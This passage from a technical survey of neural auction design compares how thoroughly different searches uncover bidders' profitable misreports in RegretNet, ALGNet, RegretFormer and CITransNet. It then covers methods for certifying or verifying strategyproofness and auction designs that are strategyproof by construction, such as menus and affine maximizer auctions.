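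The sum can also be too low. If the seller gives the discount only when both reported values are below 0.7, lying about one item gains nothing, so the sum is zero, but a buyer who reports 0.6 for both items still saves 0.1. You et al. acknowledge that the sum is not an upper bound on regret. In their five ALGNet auctions it was never below the best available estimate of regret, but they warn that it could be far too low in a network that violates strategyproofness badly.

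Their final method starts gradient searches from the single-item lies. One start combines the best lie for every item into a single report, and the others each change one item and leave the rest truthful. With ten items that makes 11 starts, which were enough for RegretNet and ALGNet. For RegretFormer they added 240 more: 80 scattered around the combined lie, 80 around the truthful report and 80 at random.

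On ALGNet, this guided search did as well as searches that took far more computation. In the three auctions with two items, it came within 0.00001 of the regret exhaustive search had found. With five bidders and ten items, it took 1.2 hours to match a result that had taken 217 hours. You et al. report no exhaustive search for RegretFormer, so its revised figures could still be too low.

### The revised figures

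| Bidders × items | Network | Revenue | Regret, original search | Regret, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | RegretNet | 0.878 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 |
| 2×2 | ALGNet | 0.880 | 0.00071 | 0.00072 |
| 2×2 | RegretFormer, budget 0.1% | 0.902 | 0.00059 | 0.02165 |
| 2×2 | RegretFormer, budget 0.01% | 0.862 | 0.00004 | 0.01831 |
| 2×5 | RegretFormer, budget 0.1% | 2.46 | 0.00154 | 0.04255 |
| 3×10 | RegretNet | 5.54 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
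| 3×10 | ALGNet | 5.55 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| 3×10 | RegretFormer, budget 0.1% | 6.18 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 |
| 5×10 | RegretNet | 6.76 | 0.00472 | 0.00525 |
| 5×10 | ALGNet | 6.74 | 0.00248 | 0.00519 |

RegretNet's figures hold up except in the largest auction, where regret rises by 11% and slightly exceeds the limit of 0.005 that Dütting and colleagues had published. ALGNet loses its apparent advantage in that auction, where its regret was about half of RegretNet's in the original figures but is about the same in the revised ones. With three bidders, the revised figures show ALGNet with almost three times RegretNet's regret for practically the same revenue.

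Part of ALGNet's correction comes from the re-run, because the "original" figures in the table are lower than the published ones. *Auction learning as a two-player game* (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020) reported regrets of 0.00193 with three bidders and 0.00385 with five. The guided search finds regrets about 2.5 and 1.4 times as large as these, rather than 3 and 2 times.

RegretFormer did much worse. In the 2×2 auction under the strict budget, the re-run network closely matched Ivanov and colleagues' published results, but the guided search found a regret of 0.018, more than 450 times what RegretFormer's own search had found. RegretNet earned more in that auction, with about a seventieth of RegretFormer's regret.

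Tightening RegretFormer's budget from 0.1% to 0.01% cut its measured regret by 93%, but the regret found by the guided search fell by only 15%. Training under the strict budget mostly removed the lies that the weak search could find and left the others in place. The problem was much smaller with a single bidder and two items, where the guided search found at most 2.3 times as much regret in RegretFormer as the weak search did.

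Ivanov and colleagues had looked for hidden regret themselves by trying lies found on other networks. They also trained a RegretNet and an EquivariantNet to copy a trained RegretFormer, searched for lies on the copies, and tried those lies on the original. With three bidders and ten items, lies found on the RegretNet copy gained 0.00258, only slightly more than the 0.00238 from lies found on RegretFormer itself. But they searched the copies with the same large steps, so this search would tend to miss the same lies.

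The comparison doesn't show that attention layers cause the hidden regret. RegretFormer differs from RegretNet in its architecture, its loss and the search it trains against, and You et al. tested RegretNet only with its original loss. A RegretNet trained under a regret budget, like those in Ivanov et al.'s experiments, might have hidden regret too.

### Is 0.37 a lot?

The largest revised figure, 0.3658 with three bidders and ten items, comes from an auction that earns 6.18. You and colleagues don't state whether their regret figures are averages per bidder or totals. The original papers on all four networks report averages per bidder, and most of the re-run figures are consistent with that. ALGNet's 0.00156, for instance, is close to the published average of 0.00193 and far from the corresponding total of 0.0058. RegretFormer's 0.00517 is the exception, because it is close to the published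 total of 0.0054 and about three times the published average.

The three bidders' regrets add up to 1.10, or 18% of revenue, if 0.3658 is an average, and to 6% of revenue if it is already a total. Neither percentage is a forecast of lost revenue, because each bidder's regret is calculated as if the other two bid truthfully, so all three may not be able to gain this much at once. The seller can also lose more or less from a lie than the liar gains.

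Comparing the gain from lying with honest bidders' profits shows how strong the incentive to lie is. The highest of three values between 0 and 1 averages 0.75, so the ten items are worth at most 7.5 to the bidders on average. After paying 6.18, truthful bidders keep at most 1.32 in total, or 0.44 each. If 0.3658 is the average gain per bidder, a single well-informed liar could increase its profit by more than 80%.

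Rahme and colleagues proposed a way to weigh revenue against regret. With one bidder, a seller can convert any auction with expected revenue $P$ and expected regret $R$ into one that has no regret and earns at least

$$P^* = \big(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{R}\big)^2$$

The seller offers every outcome of the old auction on a menu, reduces all prices by the same fraction $\delta$, and lets the buyer choose. The discount is larger on expensive outcomes, so a buyer who switches from its old outcome chooses one whose old price was at most $r/\delta$ lower, where $r$ is the buyer's regret. Revenue is therefore at least $(1-\delta)(P - R/\delta)$, and setting $\delta = \sqrt{R/P}$ gives the formula.

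When Rahme and colleagues wrote, it was a major open problem whether the same holds for several bidders, but they still used the formula to score such auctions, with $R$ as the total regret. With three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer scores 5.58 using the regret from its own search, ahead of RegretNet's 5.22. Its score is 2.07 using the regret from the guided search, or 3.54 if that regret of 0.3658 is already a total. Myerson's auction, run separately for each item, earns 5.31 with no regret.

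CITransNet's correction is smaller in absolute terms. The paper on this network, *A Context-Integrated Transformer-Based Neural Network for Auction Design* (Duan et al., 2022), describes auctions in which each bidder and each item has one of ten public types, and a bidder's value for an item depends mostly on the two types. You et al. re-tested two of these auctions. With two bidders and five items, regret rose from 0.00011 to 0.00069, still below Duan et al.'s stated limit of 0.001. With three bidders and ten items, it rose from 0.00024 to 0.00482, almost five times that limit.

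The second correction makes CITransNet's revenue result less convincing. Duan and colleagues reported revenue of 6.872 for that auction, 0.363 more than Myerson's auction earns when run separately for each item. If the regret figures are averages per bidder, that lead is about 500 times the total regret from the original search, which would make regret an implausible explanation, but only 25 times the revised total. In the two single-bidder auctions with known optima, RegretNet's revenue exceeded the optimum by 24 and 31 times its regret, so undetected lies could account for most or all of CITransNet's lead.

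### Looking for the source of regret inside the network

It is hard to tell from the size of a network's regret what causes it. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a trained CITransNet to find out which of its internal signals affect regret. Their main example has two bidders, five items and types described by continuous numbers.

Midway through its calculation, CITransNet represents each pair of bidder and item by 64 numbers, which later layers use to compute allocations and payments. Each number mixes many influences, so it is hard to interpret on its own. Kong and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the 64 numbers as a combination of "features". It can use at most 32 of its 512 features for any one pair, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific. When they fed the rewritten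 numbers back into CITransNet, the auction behaved almost exactly as before. For example, payments changed by a total of only 0.0005 per auction on average.

A language model then wrote a short description of each feature, such as "the focal bidder's payment is small relative to allocated value". To test the descriptions, Kong and colleagues had the model use them in a separate session to predict whether a feature would be active in auctions it had not seen. Its predictions of activity were right 63% of the time, and it identified 67% of the active cases. Guessing would have scored about 50% on both measures, so the descriptions are only rough guides.

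Changing the features directly gives stronger evidence. Kong and colleagues switched each feature off, halved it and doubled it, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. For 165 of the 512 features, this moved some outcome, such as revenue or the share of its value that a bidder pays, steadily in the expected direction. They searched again for profitable lies at each strength. Strengthening the feature raised regret for 26 of the 165 and lowered it for 17. The other 122 had no statistically clear effect on regret.

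Of the 43 features that affected regret, 28 belong to the group linked to the share of value that a bidder pays. Of these 28, 17 raise regret and 11 lower it. The two features with the largest effects are active when a bidder wins items at low prices, and doubling them raised average regret by 0.033 and 0.030. This makes sense because low prices for some reports give bidders with other values a reason to submit the same reports.

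Kong and colleagues suggest that designers might eventually adjust such features to balance revenue against regret. Their results are more useful for finding what makes an auction manipulable than for fixing it. The strongest regret-lowering feature had about a sixteenth of the effect of the strongest regret-raising one, partly because measured regret was already small and can't fall below zero. The number of features of each kind also varied between auctions, from 37 that raised regret and 43 that lowered it in a version with one item to 43 and 10 in a version with five items and ten discrete types.

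All these counts depend on a weak search. Kong and colleagues used three rounds of 20 random starts, with 200 Adam steps of size 0.001 from each start. CITransNet's original test used more starts, with the same number and size of steps. In the re-test with two bidders and five items, it found only about a sixth of the regret that the guided search found. The auction in that re-test appears to be the same as Kong and colleagues' version with discrete types.

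In 200 steps of 0.001, the search can move a report by about 0.2 on each item. A random start is that close to a given lie on all five items only about 1% of the time, so even 60 starts would, more often than not, all be too far away to reach it. The search may still find a less profitable lie near one of its starts, but it can't reliably reach the best one.

The largest increases are probably real, because a search can't find a gain of 0.03 where none exists, and even the guided search found a regret of only 0.0007 in a similar unmodified auction. The decreases are harder to interpret, because strengthening a feature could make profitable lies harder to find without making them less profitable. The steepest decrease was less than 0.001 per unit of feature strength, which is small enough for this to explain. Repeating the 17 measurements with a guided search would help to show whether lies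 became less profitable or only harder to find.

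## What can be proved about a network that has already been trained?

Even a guided search for profitable lies can miss a better one. A seller who wants a guarantee needs certified regret, which is a proved upper limit on how much a bidder can gain by lying. How useful the proof is depends on which valuation profiles it covers.

A proof for a single profile $v$ shows that $\text{rgt}_i(v) \le c$, so bidder $i$ cannot gain more than $c$ by misreporting there, but it implies nothing about other profiles. A proof about the average shows that $\mathbb{E}_v[\text{rgt}_i(v)] \le c$, which still allows large gains at rare profiles. A proof for all profiles shows that $\max_v \text{rgt}_i(v) \le c$, and if $c = 0$ the auction is strategyproof. Researchers have produced all three kinds of proof, but for different auctions and with very different amounts of effort.

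### The best lie at one profile

In their 2020 paper on certification, Curry and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They fixed everybody's true values and had a solver find the report that maximises one bidder's utility. The solver splits the problem into cases and computes an upper limit on the bidder's utility in each. It discards a case if the limit is no higher than the utility from the best lie found so far. When no cases are left, no better lie exists, so the exact regret at that profile is known.

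The solver needs a description of the network in linear equations and inequalities. The weighted sums inside a network are already linear, but the functions applied to them usually aren't. The certified networks therefore use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Let $\hat x$ be a unit's input, $x$ its output, and $l$ and $u$ known lower and upper limits on the input. A variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1 then describes the unit exactly:

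$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge \hat x, \qquad x \le u\,\delta, \qquad x \le \hat x - l\,(1-\delta)$$

The output has to equal the input if $\delta = 1$ and zero if $\delta = 0$. Suppose the limits are $-2$ and 3 and the input is 1.5. Then $\delta = 0$ would require an output that is both at most 0 and at least 1.5, which is impossible, so the solver has to set $\delta = 1$, and the output is 1.5.

Every such variable can double the number of cases, and the networks had one or two layers of 128 units. But a unit whose input is always positive or always negative needs no variable, because its output is then linear or zero. Curry and colleagues added a term to the training loss that favors such units. In the auction with one bidder and two items, this cut the average solving time from 25.6 to 7.2 seconds per profile.

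RegretNet's softmax, which turns scores into winning probabilities, has no exact linear description because it uses exponentials. Curry and colleagues replaced it with the sparsemax, which picks the valid set of probabilities closest to the scores:

$$\text{sparsemax}(s) = \arg\min_{z} \ \lVert z - s \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } z \ge 0, \ \ \textstyle\sum_k z_k = 1$$

The sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and replaces negative results with zero. For scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the amount is 0.1 and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, whereas the softmax would give 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. Because the sparsemax is piecewise linear, the solver can handle it much like a ReLU unit.

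Individual rationality was harder to encode. RegretNet guarantees it by charging each bidder a fraction of the reported value of its allocation. During the search for a profitable lie, the fraction, the allocation probabilities and the report are all unknown, so the payment is a nonlinear product of unknowns. Curry and colleagues tried keeping the payment rule and using a solver that can handle such products, which preserves the guarantee but can be slow. They also trained networks that output the payment directly, with a penalty for charging bidders more than their allocation was worth to them.

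Training with the penalty was unstable, so they first trained an ordinary RegretNet and then trained the new network to imitate it. The new network overcharged truthful bidders at about 5% of profiles, by at most 0.0083. Cancelling those sales lowered revenue by less than 1%. With one bidder and two items, solving took 0.034 seconds per profile, versus 7.2 for the version that keeps the guarantee. With two bidders and two items the speedup was much smaller, from 5.8 to 5.5 seconds for one bidder and from 7.5 to 2.5 for the other.

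Gradient search missed much of the regret found by the exact method. After 1,000 steps, its average regret was between 53% and 84% of the average certified regret, depending on the network and the bidder. The two averages come from different random profiles, so the percentages are slightly imprecise, but the gradient figure was lower in all nine comparisons. Certification also identified the few profiles with a regret of about 0.1, several times the average.

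These certificates apply only to the modified networks. In the two-bidder, two-item auction, those networks earned about as much as the original RegretNet. However, their average certified regret was more than ten times the limit of 0.001 that Dütting and colleagues had reported from gradient search. Curry and colleagues couldn't tell whether the architecture or the training settings caused the weaker performance. Their method makes regret exactly measurable but doesn't make the auction strategyproof, as *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) points out.

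The other obstacle is time. With two bidders and three items, the solver took an average of 161 seconds to check one bidder at one profile, so checking 1,000 profiles would take about 45 hours. The average was 5 seconds with three bidders and two items, and 72 seconds with three bidders and three items. Extra items add more time than extra bidders because the solver has to search over another reported value for each item, while the other bidders' reports stay fixed.

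Curry and colleagues expected certification to get faster, since better rules for splitting problems into cases had already sped it up for image classifiers. There is little sign of such progress in auction research. *Data Market Design through Deep Learning* (Ravindranath, Jiang and Parkes, September 2026) reviews work on learned mechanisms, and the only work it cites on certifying regret is Curry and colleagues' 2020 paper. The newest verification of auction networks, also from 2026, still uses mixed-integer programs and needs 21 to 100 minutes for a single-item auction with five bidders. It covers every profile at once, so its times aren't directly comparable with those from 2020.

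### Limits on average regret

A seller may be satisfied with a low average. The theorem with which Dütting and colleagues extend training regret to new profiles gives an upper limit on it. If there are $L$ training profiles and $\widehat{\text{rgt}}_i$ is bidder $i$'s average regret on them, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{rgt}_i \ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \widehat{\text{rgt}}_i + 2\Delta_L + C'\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{L}}$$

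Here $C'$ is a constant, and $\Delta_L$ allows for the possibility that training has fitted the network to its particular sample. It grows with the number of weights and shrinks as the sample grows. For a RegretNet with $R$ hidden layers of $K$ units, $d$ weights in total and a limit $W$ on their combined size, $\Delta_L$ is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{R\,d\,\log\!\big(L\,W\max\{K, mn\}\big)}{L}}$$

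The proof gives little practical reassurance at the network sizes researchers have used. For two bidders and two items, RegretNet's two networks each have two hidden layers of 100 units, with about 21,600 weights in total. With 640,000 training profiles, and even with $W$ and the constant set as low as 1, the expression is about 1.1. The limit on regret includes it twice, which adds an allowance of about 2.2. This is more than anyone could gain by lying, because the theorem scales values so that no bundle is worth more than 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.01 would take roughly 80,000 times as many profiles.

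The theorem also assumes the exact best lie at every training profile, which a gradient search can't guarantee. A second theorem in the 2019 version of the paper drops this assumption. For each training profile, the program draws $Q$ random misreports and keeps the most profitable one. The proof requires that a small change in a report never changes the allocation or payment by more than $\mathcal{L}$ times as much. It then adds an allowance for the lies that the sample missed, which is proportional to

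$$\mathcal{L}\left(\frac{\log(\cdots)}{Q}\right)^{1/D}$$

where $D$ is the number of values a bidder reports and the logarithm again depends on the size of the network. Halving this allowance takes four times as many misreports with two items, but 1,024 times as many with ten. The reason is that random points soon become sparse as the number of items grows. Among 100 random reports, the one nearest to the best lie is typically within about 0.05 of it on both of two items. With ten items, it is typically off by 0.3 or more on at least one of them.

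Dütting and colleagues also trained networks against 100 random misreports per profile. In the small auctions, results were similar to those of gradient search and training was about four times faster. In the larger auctions, regret was higher, which they attribute to too few misreports. The factor $\mathcal{L}$ is another weakness, because an auction network's output changes sharply wherever a slightly higher bid wins an item.

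Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, bound a different quantity. They consider a bidder who knows its own values but only the distribution of its rivals' values, and ask how much it could gain on average from the same lie:

$$\gamma_i = \max_{v_i,\,r} \ \big[\,U_i(r \mid v_i) - U_i(v_i \mid v_i)\,\big]$$

Here $U_i(r \mid v_i)$ is the average utility of a bidder with values $v_i$ who reports $r$ while its rivals are truthful. If $\gamma_i$ is zero for every bidder, the auction is Bayesian incentive compatible. In expected ex post regret, the bidder can choose a different lie for each set of rival bids, and the gain is averaged over both the rival bids and the bidder's own values. In $\gamma_i$, the bidder must use the same lie against all rival bids, but the measure is the worst case over the bidder's own values. In a first-price auction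 with two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bidder with a value of 1 does best by bidding 0.5, which wins half the time and gains 0.25 on average, so $\gamma_i$ is 0.25. The expected ex post regret is 1/6.

To estimate $\gamma_i$, Balcan and colleagues draw samples of the rivals' values. They calculate the average gain over these samples for every pair of true value and misreport on a finite grid, and take the largest average. The best misreport may not be on the grid, so they also prove a bound on how much gain the grid can miss.

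An example adapted from their paper shows when a grid works and when it fails. A bidder in a first-price auction has a value of 1, and the sampled rival bids are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. On a grid with steps of 0.25, the best bid is 0.5, which beats two of the four rivals and gains 0.25 on average. This is fairly close to the best possible average gain of almost 0.3, which comes from bidding just above 0.4 or 0.6. If the rival bids instead all lie between 0.775 and 0.85, no bid on the grid gains anything, because a bid of 0.75 loses to all of them and a bid of 1 leaves no profit. A bid just above 0.85 would still earn almost 0.15.

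The estimate is therefore reliable only if the bids at which the outcome jumps are spread out. Balcan and colleagues prove that these bids are spread out enough in several common auctions, including first-price auctions, as long as no narrow range of values is too likely. The estimation error then shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so quadrupling the samples roughly halves the error.

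Balcan and colleagues did not apply the method to neural networks, and the grid would be impractical for large auctions. With 11 levels per value, the grid contains 14,641 pairs of true and reported values for two items but about $7 \times 10^{20}$ for ten. They also leave out ex post gains, because these depend on the worst profile, and no sample can show how bad that profile is.

If a network is small enough to certify, the seller can bound its average regret more simply, by drawing new profiles at random, computing the exact regret at each and estimating the average from that sample. In one of the networks with two bidders and two items that Curry and colleagues certified, the first bidder's regret at 1,000 random profiles averaged 0.013, with a standard deviation of 0.015. The average over the whole distribution is therefore between about 0.012 and 0.014, with 95% confidence. The number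 of weights doesn't affect this interval, because the network was fixed before anyone drew the profiles. The sample can still miss rare profiles with high regret. Even if regret were below some level at all 1,000 profiles, up to 0.3% of all profiles could exceed that level, at the same confidence.

### Why a monotone allocation is enough for one item

A proof for all profiles is easier in a single-item auction, where each bidder reports only one number. In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer use a property of the allocation rule called monotonicity, which means that a winner who raises its bid still wins, whatever the others bid.

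Suppose the other bids are fixed and a bidder wins with any bid above 0.4. If the price is 0.4, truthful bidding is best for the same reason as in a second-price auction.

Now suppose that bids between 0.4 and 0.5 win, bids between 0.5 and 0.7 lose, and bids above 0.7 win. If the price is still the lowest winning bid, a bidder with a value of 0.6 loses by telling the truth but can bid 0.45, win, pay 0.4 and gain 0.2. Changing the prices wouldn't help, because the auction would have to charge at least 0.6 for a bid of 0.45 to deter this lie, and a truthful bidder with a value of 0.45 would then pay more than the item is worth to it.

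A deterministic single-item auction therefore has to be monotone if it is to be strategyproof and individually rational. If it is monotone and losers pay nothing, the winner has to pay its critical payment, the lowest bid with which it would still have won:

$$p_i(b_{-i}) = \inf\{\, b_i' : \text{bidder } i \text{ wins at } (b_i', b_{-i}) \,\}$$

The network only has to learn who wins, and a proof of monotonicity is then a proof of strategyproofness.

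### Learning and verifying the allocation

Myerson's formula solves the single-item problem when bidders' values are independent. Guo and colleagues study correlated values, where one bidder's bid carries information about another's value. Suppose half the time bidder 1 values the item at 1 and bidder 2 values it at 0, and the other half bidder 1 values it at 0.5 and bidder 2 at a tiny positive amount. The seller can charge bidder 1 a price of 1 when bidder 2 bids 0 and a price of 0.5 otherwise, earning about 0.75 on average. If a higher bid from bidder 2 could never lower bidder 1's price, the seller could earn only about 0.5. For three or more correlated bidders, even approximating the best deterministic auction is NP-hard.

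Guo and colleagues train their network to imitate a rule that gives the item to the bidder with the highest marginal profit. Marginal profit is a variant of Myerson's priority level, calculated from the bidder's value distribution given the other bids. For a bidder whose value $x$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it is $2x - 1$ when $x$ is above 0.5 and zero below. The rule sets an upper limit on the revenue of any deterministic strategyproof auction, but it is rarely monotone when values are correlated. When a winner raises its bid, its rivals' conditional distributions change, and a rival's marginal profit may become the highest.

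The network has two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, with one output for each bidder and one for not selling. The highest output determines the outcome. A network this small can learn the broad pattern of the target rule but not its finer details, which include many of the monotonicity violations. The network's allocation is therefore often monotone even when the target isn't.

To check this, the solver looks for a violation. For a given bidder $i$ and a different outcome $j$ (another bidder wins, or nobody does), it chooses all the other bids and two bids $b_i \le b_i'$ to

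$$\text{maximise } \ b_i' - b_i \quad \text{such that } i \text{ wins with } b_i \text{ and } j \text{ occurs with } b_i'$$

If bids from 0.4 to 0.5 and above 0.7 win, the solver finds a gap of 0.3, between a winning bid of 0.4 and a losing bid of 0.7. The allocation is monotone if, for every combination of $i$ and $j$, the largest gap is zero or no such pair of bids exists. Checking this takes $n^2$ programs for $n$ bidders, or 25 for five bidders. The solver can choose all the bids, so the proof covers the whole continuous range of profiles. The proof also avoids the products that made RegretNet's payments hard to certify, because it involves no payment network.

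If the check fails, the simplest remedy is to train again from a new random start. In nearly all the two-bidder auctions, the first attempt was monotone. With three to five bidders, at least six out of ten attempts were monotone.

Another remedy is to continue training on the violations that the solver found. Each violation is a pair of bids where the higher bid loses. During training, the softmax turns the network's outputs into winning probabilities, and a penalty applies whenever the higher bid has the lower probability. This often, but not always, removes the violations.

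The last remedy is applied during the auction. Once the bids are in, the solver holds the rivals' bids constant and finds the highest bid at which the tentative winner would have lost. That bid becomes the minimum price. In the example, the price rises from 0.4 to 0.7. A bidder who bids 0.8 still wins but pays 0.7, while one who bids 0.45 no longer wins and the item stays unsold. A bidder who values the item at 0.6 now gains nothing by bidding 0.45. The repair makes any trained network of this kind strategyproof, but some sales are lost.

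A separate adjustment raises the price further when that would increase expected revenue. If the network's critical payment is 0.37 and the bidder's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the auction charges 0.5 instead. This gives the bidder no incentive to misreport, because the new price depends only on the other bids.

### What the verified auctions earn

For comparison, Guo and colleagues built an exactly strategyproof version of RegretNet. They trained an allocation network and a payment network together in the usual way, but with ReLU units and only two layers of 50 units each. They then discarded the payment network, verified that the allocation was monotone, and set the winner's payment to the critical payment. All the networks in the reported results passed verification without training on counterexamples.

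The table shows how far average revenue fell short of the upper limit. The distributions are artificial, and most were randomly generated. It may be impossible for a strategyproof auction to reach the limit, so the shortfall from the best strategyproof auction may be smaller.

| Bidders | Network trained on marginal profit | Exact RegretNet | Second-price auction with best reserve | Myerson's auction, ignoring correlation |
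|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

With five bidders, the exact RegretNet earned less than a second-price auction with a well-chosen reserve price. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RegretNet, which learned only from sampled bids, while the other network's training target requires the exact distribution. Guo and colleagues trained both networks for the same number of steps and did little to tune RegretNet. They suggest RegretNet may need much more training with three or more bidders.

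They also tested networks that are monotone by design. The best had a gap of 3.3% with five bidders, which was also worse than the second-price auction. One reason is that these designs never let a rival's higher bid lower a bidder's price, which rules out auctions like the one that earned 0.75 in the earlier example. Checking an unrestricted network after training avoids this limitation.

The average gap was 2.0%, compared with 22% for the second-price auction, on three distributions built from real bids in eBay auctions, Ethereum block building and an American electricity market. The eBay distribution comes from only 13 auctions in which the same two people took part, and all three distributions were built by treating past bids as if they were the bidders' true values.

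Guo and colleagues also designed two distributions to be especially difficult and trained 100 networks on each. The best networks that were monotone without help earned 0.435 and 0.452. The best that still needed the repair after training on counterexamples earned 0.444 and 0.463. Part of this improvement is probably sampling error, since 0.444 exceeds the estimated upper limit of 0.440. The repair can also reduce earnings. In the hardest random five-bidder auction, the best network that never became monotone earned 0.655 after repair, while networks that were monotone from the start reached 0.684.

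### Limits of the proof

Verification is practical only for very small networks. The main networks have 40 hidden units, and each program must include two copies of the network, one for each of the two bids it compares. The exact RegretNet, which has 100 hidden units in its allocation network, took between 21 and 100 minutes to verify with five bidders. The main networks' small size is partly an advantage because it smooths out violations, but a more complicated allocation might need more units than the solver can handle.

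The proof also covers only the network. Guo and colleagues suggest auditing an existing mechanism, such as one written in code, by training a network to imitate it and then verifying the network. This can mislead, because many of their own networks passed the monotonicity check although the rule they imitated was not monotone. Verification therefore doesn't show that the original rule is safe, though a seller can safely run the verified network in its place.

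The method extends to several identical units if each bidder wants only one. Each bidder still reports a single number, so "raising a bid" has a clear meaning. With two units and three to five bidders, the average gap was 0.67%, compared with 5.1% for the corresponding standard auction with a reserve price.

When the items differ, a bidder reports several values, so there is no single lowest winning bid from which to derive the payment, and the seller has to keep and verify the payment network too. A proof for all profiles would also require the solver to choose the bidder's true values along with the lie. The value of an allocation would then be a product of unknown values and unknown probabilities, the same kind of expression that slowed the certification of RegretNet's payments. Curry and colleagues avoided this product in the allocation's value by fixing the profile. GemNet, a network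 for auctions with several items, instead adjusts the prices on each bidder's menu after training.

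## Can a learned auction be built so that lying never pays?

A designer can search only among auctions in which lying never pays, whatever weights the network learns. RegretNet instead relies on training to remove profitable lies. With one item, a monotone allocation guarantees that lying never pays, as in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*. With several items and one bidder, a price list is enough. The problem is much harder with several items and several bidders, because the auction must not give two bidders the same item.

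### A menu for one bidder

For one buyer and two items with independent, uniform values between 0 and 1, the optimal auction is a menu with four entries. The buyer can get nothing and pay nothing, buy either item for 2/3, or buy both for $(4-\sqrt{2})/3$, which is about 0.862. The buyer reports its values and receives the entry that is best for a buyer with those values.

A buyer who values each item at 0.5 gets both, which are worth 1 to it, and gains 0.138. A different report could only move it to another entry. Either item alone would cost 0.167 more than it is worth to the buyer, and the empty entry would bring no gain. A buyer with values of 0.9 and 0.1 gets the first item alone and gains 0.233, compared with 0.138 for the pair. Lying can't help at any other values either, because a report changes which entry the buyer gets but not what the entries cost.

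Every strategyproof auction for one buyer is equivalent to letting the buyer choose from a menu of every combination of items and payment that some report produces. If a truthful report didn't get the buyer the best combination on the menu, the buyer would gain by submitting the report that does, so the auction wouldn't be strategyproof. Economists call this equivalence the taxation principle. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (2026) uses the version for several buyers, in which each buyer has a menu that may depend on the other buyers' reports but not on that buyer's own report.

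RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RegretNet, and MenuNet, which Shen, Tang and Zuo published in 2019, learn menus for a single buyer. Entry $k$ consists of a probability $\alpha_j^{(k)}$ of receiving each item $j$ and a price $\beta^{(k)}$. A buyer with values $v$ gains

$$u(v) = \max_k \Big\{ \sum_{j} \alpha_j^{(k)} v_j - \beta^{(k)} \Big\}$$

One menu entry always gives the buyer nothing and charges nothing, so a truthful buyer can't lose. The training program samples buyers, works out which entry each would choose, and adjusts the probabilities and prices to raise the average payment. Regret is zero at every setting of the weights, so training needs no regret penalty and no search for profitable lies. According to *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, both groups also proved some of their learned menus optimal, including some that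 were previously unknown.

The maximum in the formula makes training harder. A tiny price rise usually leaves the buyer's choice unchanged but occasionally changes it abruptly, so the gradient does not reflect lost sales. During training, the program therefore uses a softmax to spread the buyer's choice over the entries.

The finished auction has to use the true maximum, or buyers could again gain by lying. If it instead applied the softmax to five times the utilities, the buyer who values each item at 0.5 would get the pair 52% of the time and an overpriced single item 22% of the time, for an average gain of 0.034. By reporting a value of 1 for each item, the buyer would get the pair 96% of the time and raise that average gain to 0.127.

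### Affine maximizer auctions

With several bidders, a seller could give each bidder a separate menu, with prices that depend on the others' bids, but two bidders' best entries might then include the same item. An affine maximizer auction avoids this by choosing one allocation from a single list, where each allocation specifies what every bidder gets.

Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment*, set out the standard rule. The auction has a list of allocations $A_1, \dots, A_S$, a positive weight $w_i$ for each bidder and a boost $\lambda_k$ for each allocation. It chooses the allocation $k^*$ with the highest score

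$$W(k) = \sum_{i} w_i\, v_i(A_k) + \lambda_k$$

where $v_i(A_k)$ is what the allocation is worth to bidder $i$ according to its report. Let $W_{-i}(k)$ be the same score without bidder $i$'s term. Bidder $i$ pays

$$p_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\Big[\max_k W_{-i}(k) - W_{-i}(k^*)\Big]$$

Each bidder pays the amount by which its presence lowers the rest of the score, divided by its weight. If all weights are 1 and all boosts are 0, the result is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction.

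Suppose two bidders value a single item at 0.8 and 0.5. With equal weights of 1, a boost of 0.6 for the seller keeping the item acts as a reserve price, so the high bidder wins and pays 0.6. If the seller drops the boost and gives the low bidder a weight of 2, that bidder wins with a score of 1.0 and pays half of 0.8, or 0.4. Favouring a bidder who usually has low values can raise revenue, because its rival must beat a higher score and pays more when it wins.

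Substituting the payment into the bidder's utility shows why truthful reporting is best:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\Big[\, w_i\, v_i(A_{k^*}) + W_{-i}(k^*) - \max_k W_{-i}(k) \Big]$$

Here $v_i$ is the bidder's true value. The maximum at the end doesn't depend on the bidder's report. The other two terms add up to the score of the chosen allocation, calculated with the bidder's true values. If the bidder is truthful, the auction maximises this sum, so lying can't lead to a better result. The argument works for any weights, boosts and list of allocations, so training can adjust them freely as long as they don't depend on the bids.

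Earlier researchers tuned the weights and boosts but used a fixed list of every possible way to hand out the items. With $n$ bidders and $m$ items, that list has $(n+1)^m$ entries, or 9 for two bidders and two items and more than a million for three bidders and ten items. Lottery AMA, from *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, learns the list as well. Its allocations can award items with fractional probabilities. Training typically starts from 4,096 random allocations, and the finished auction uses very few of them. With one bidder, Lottery AMA reduces to a menu like RochetNet's, in which each boost is a price with its sign reversed.

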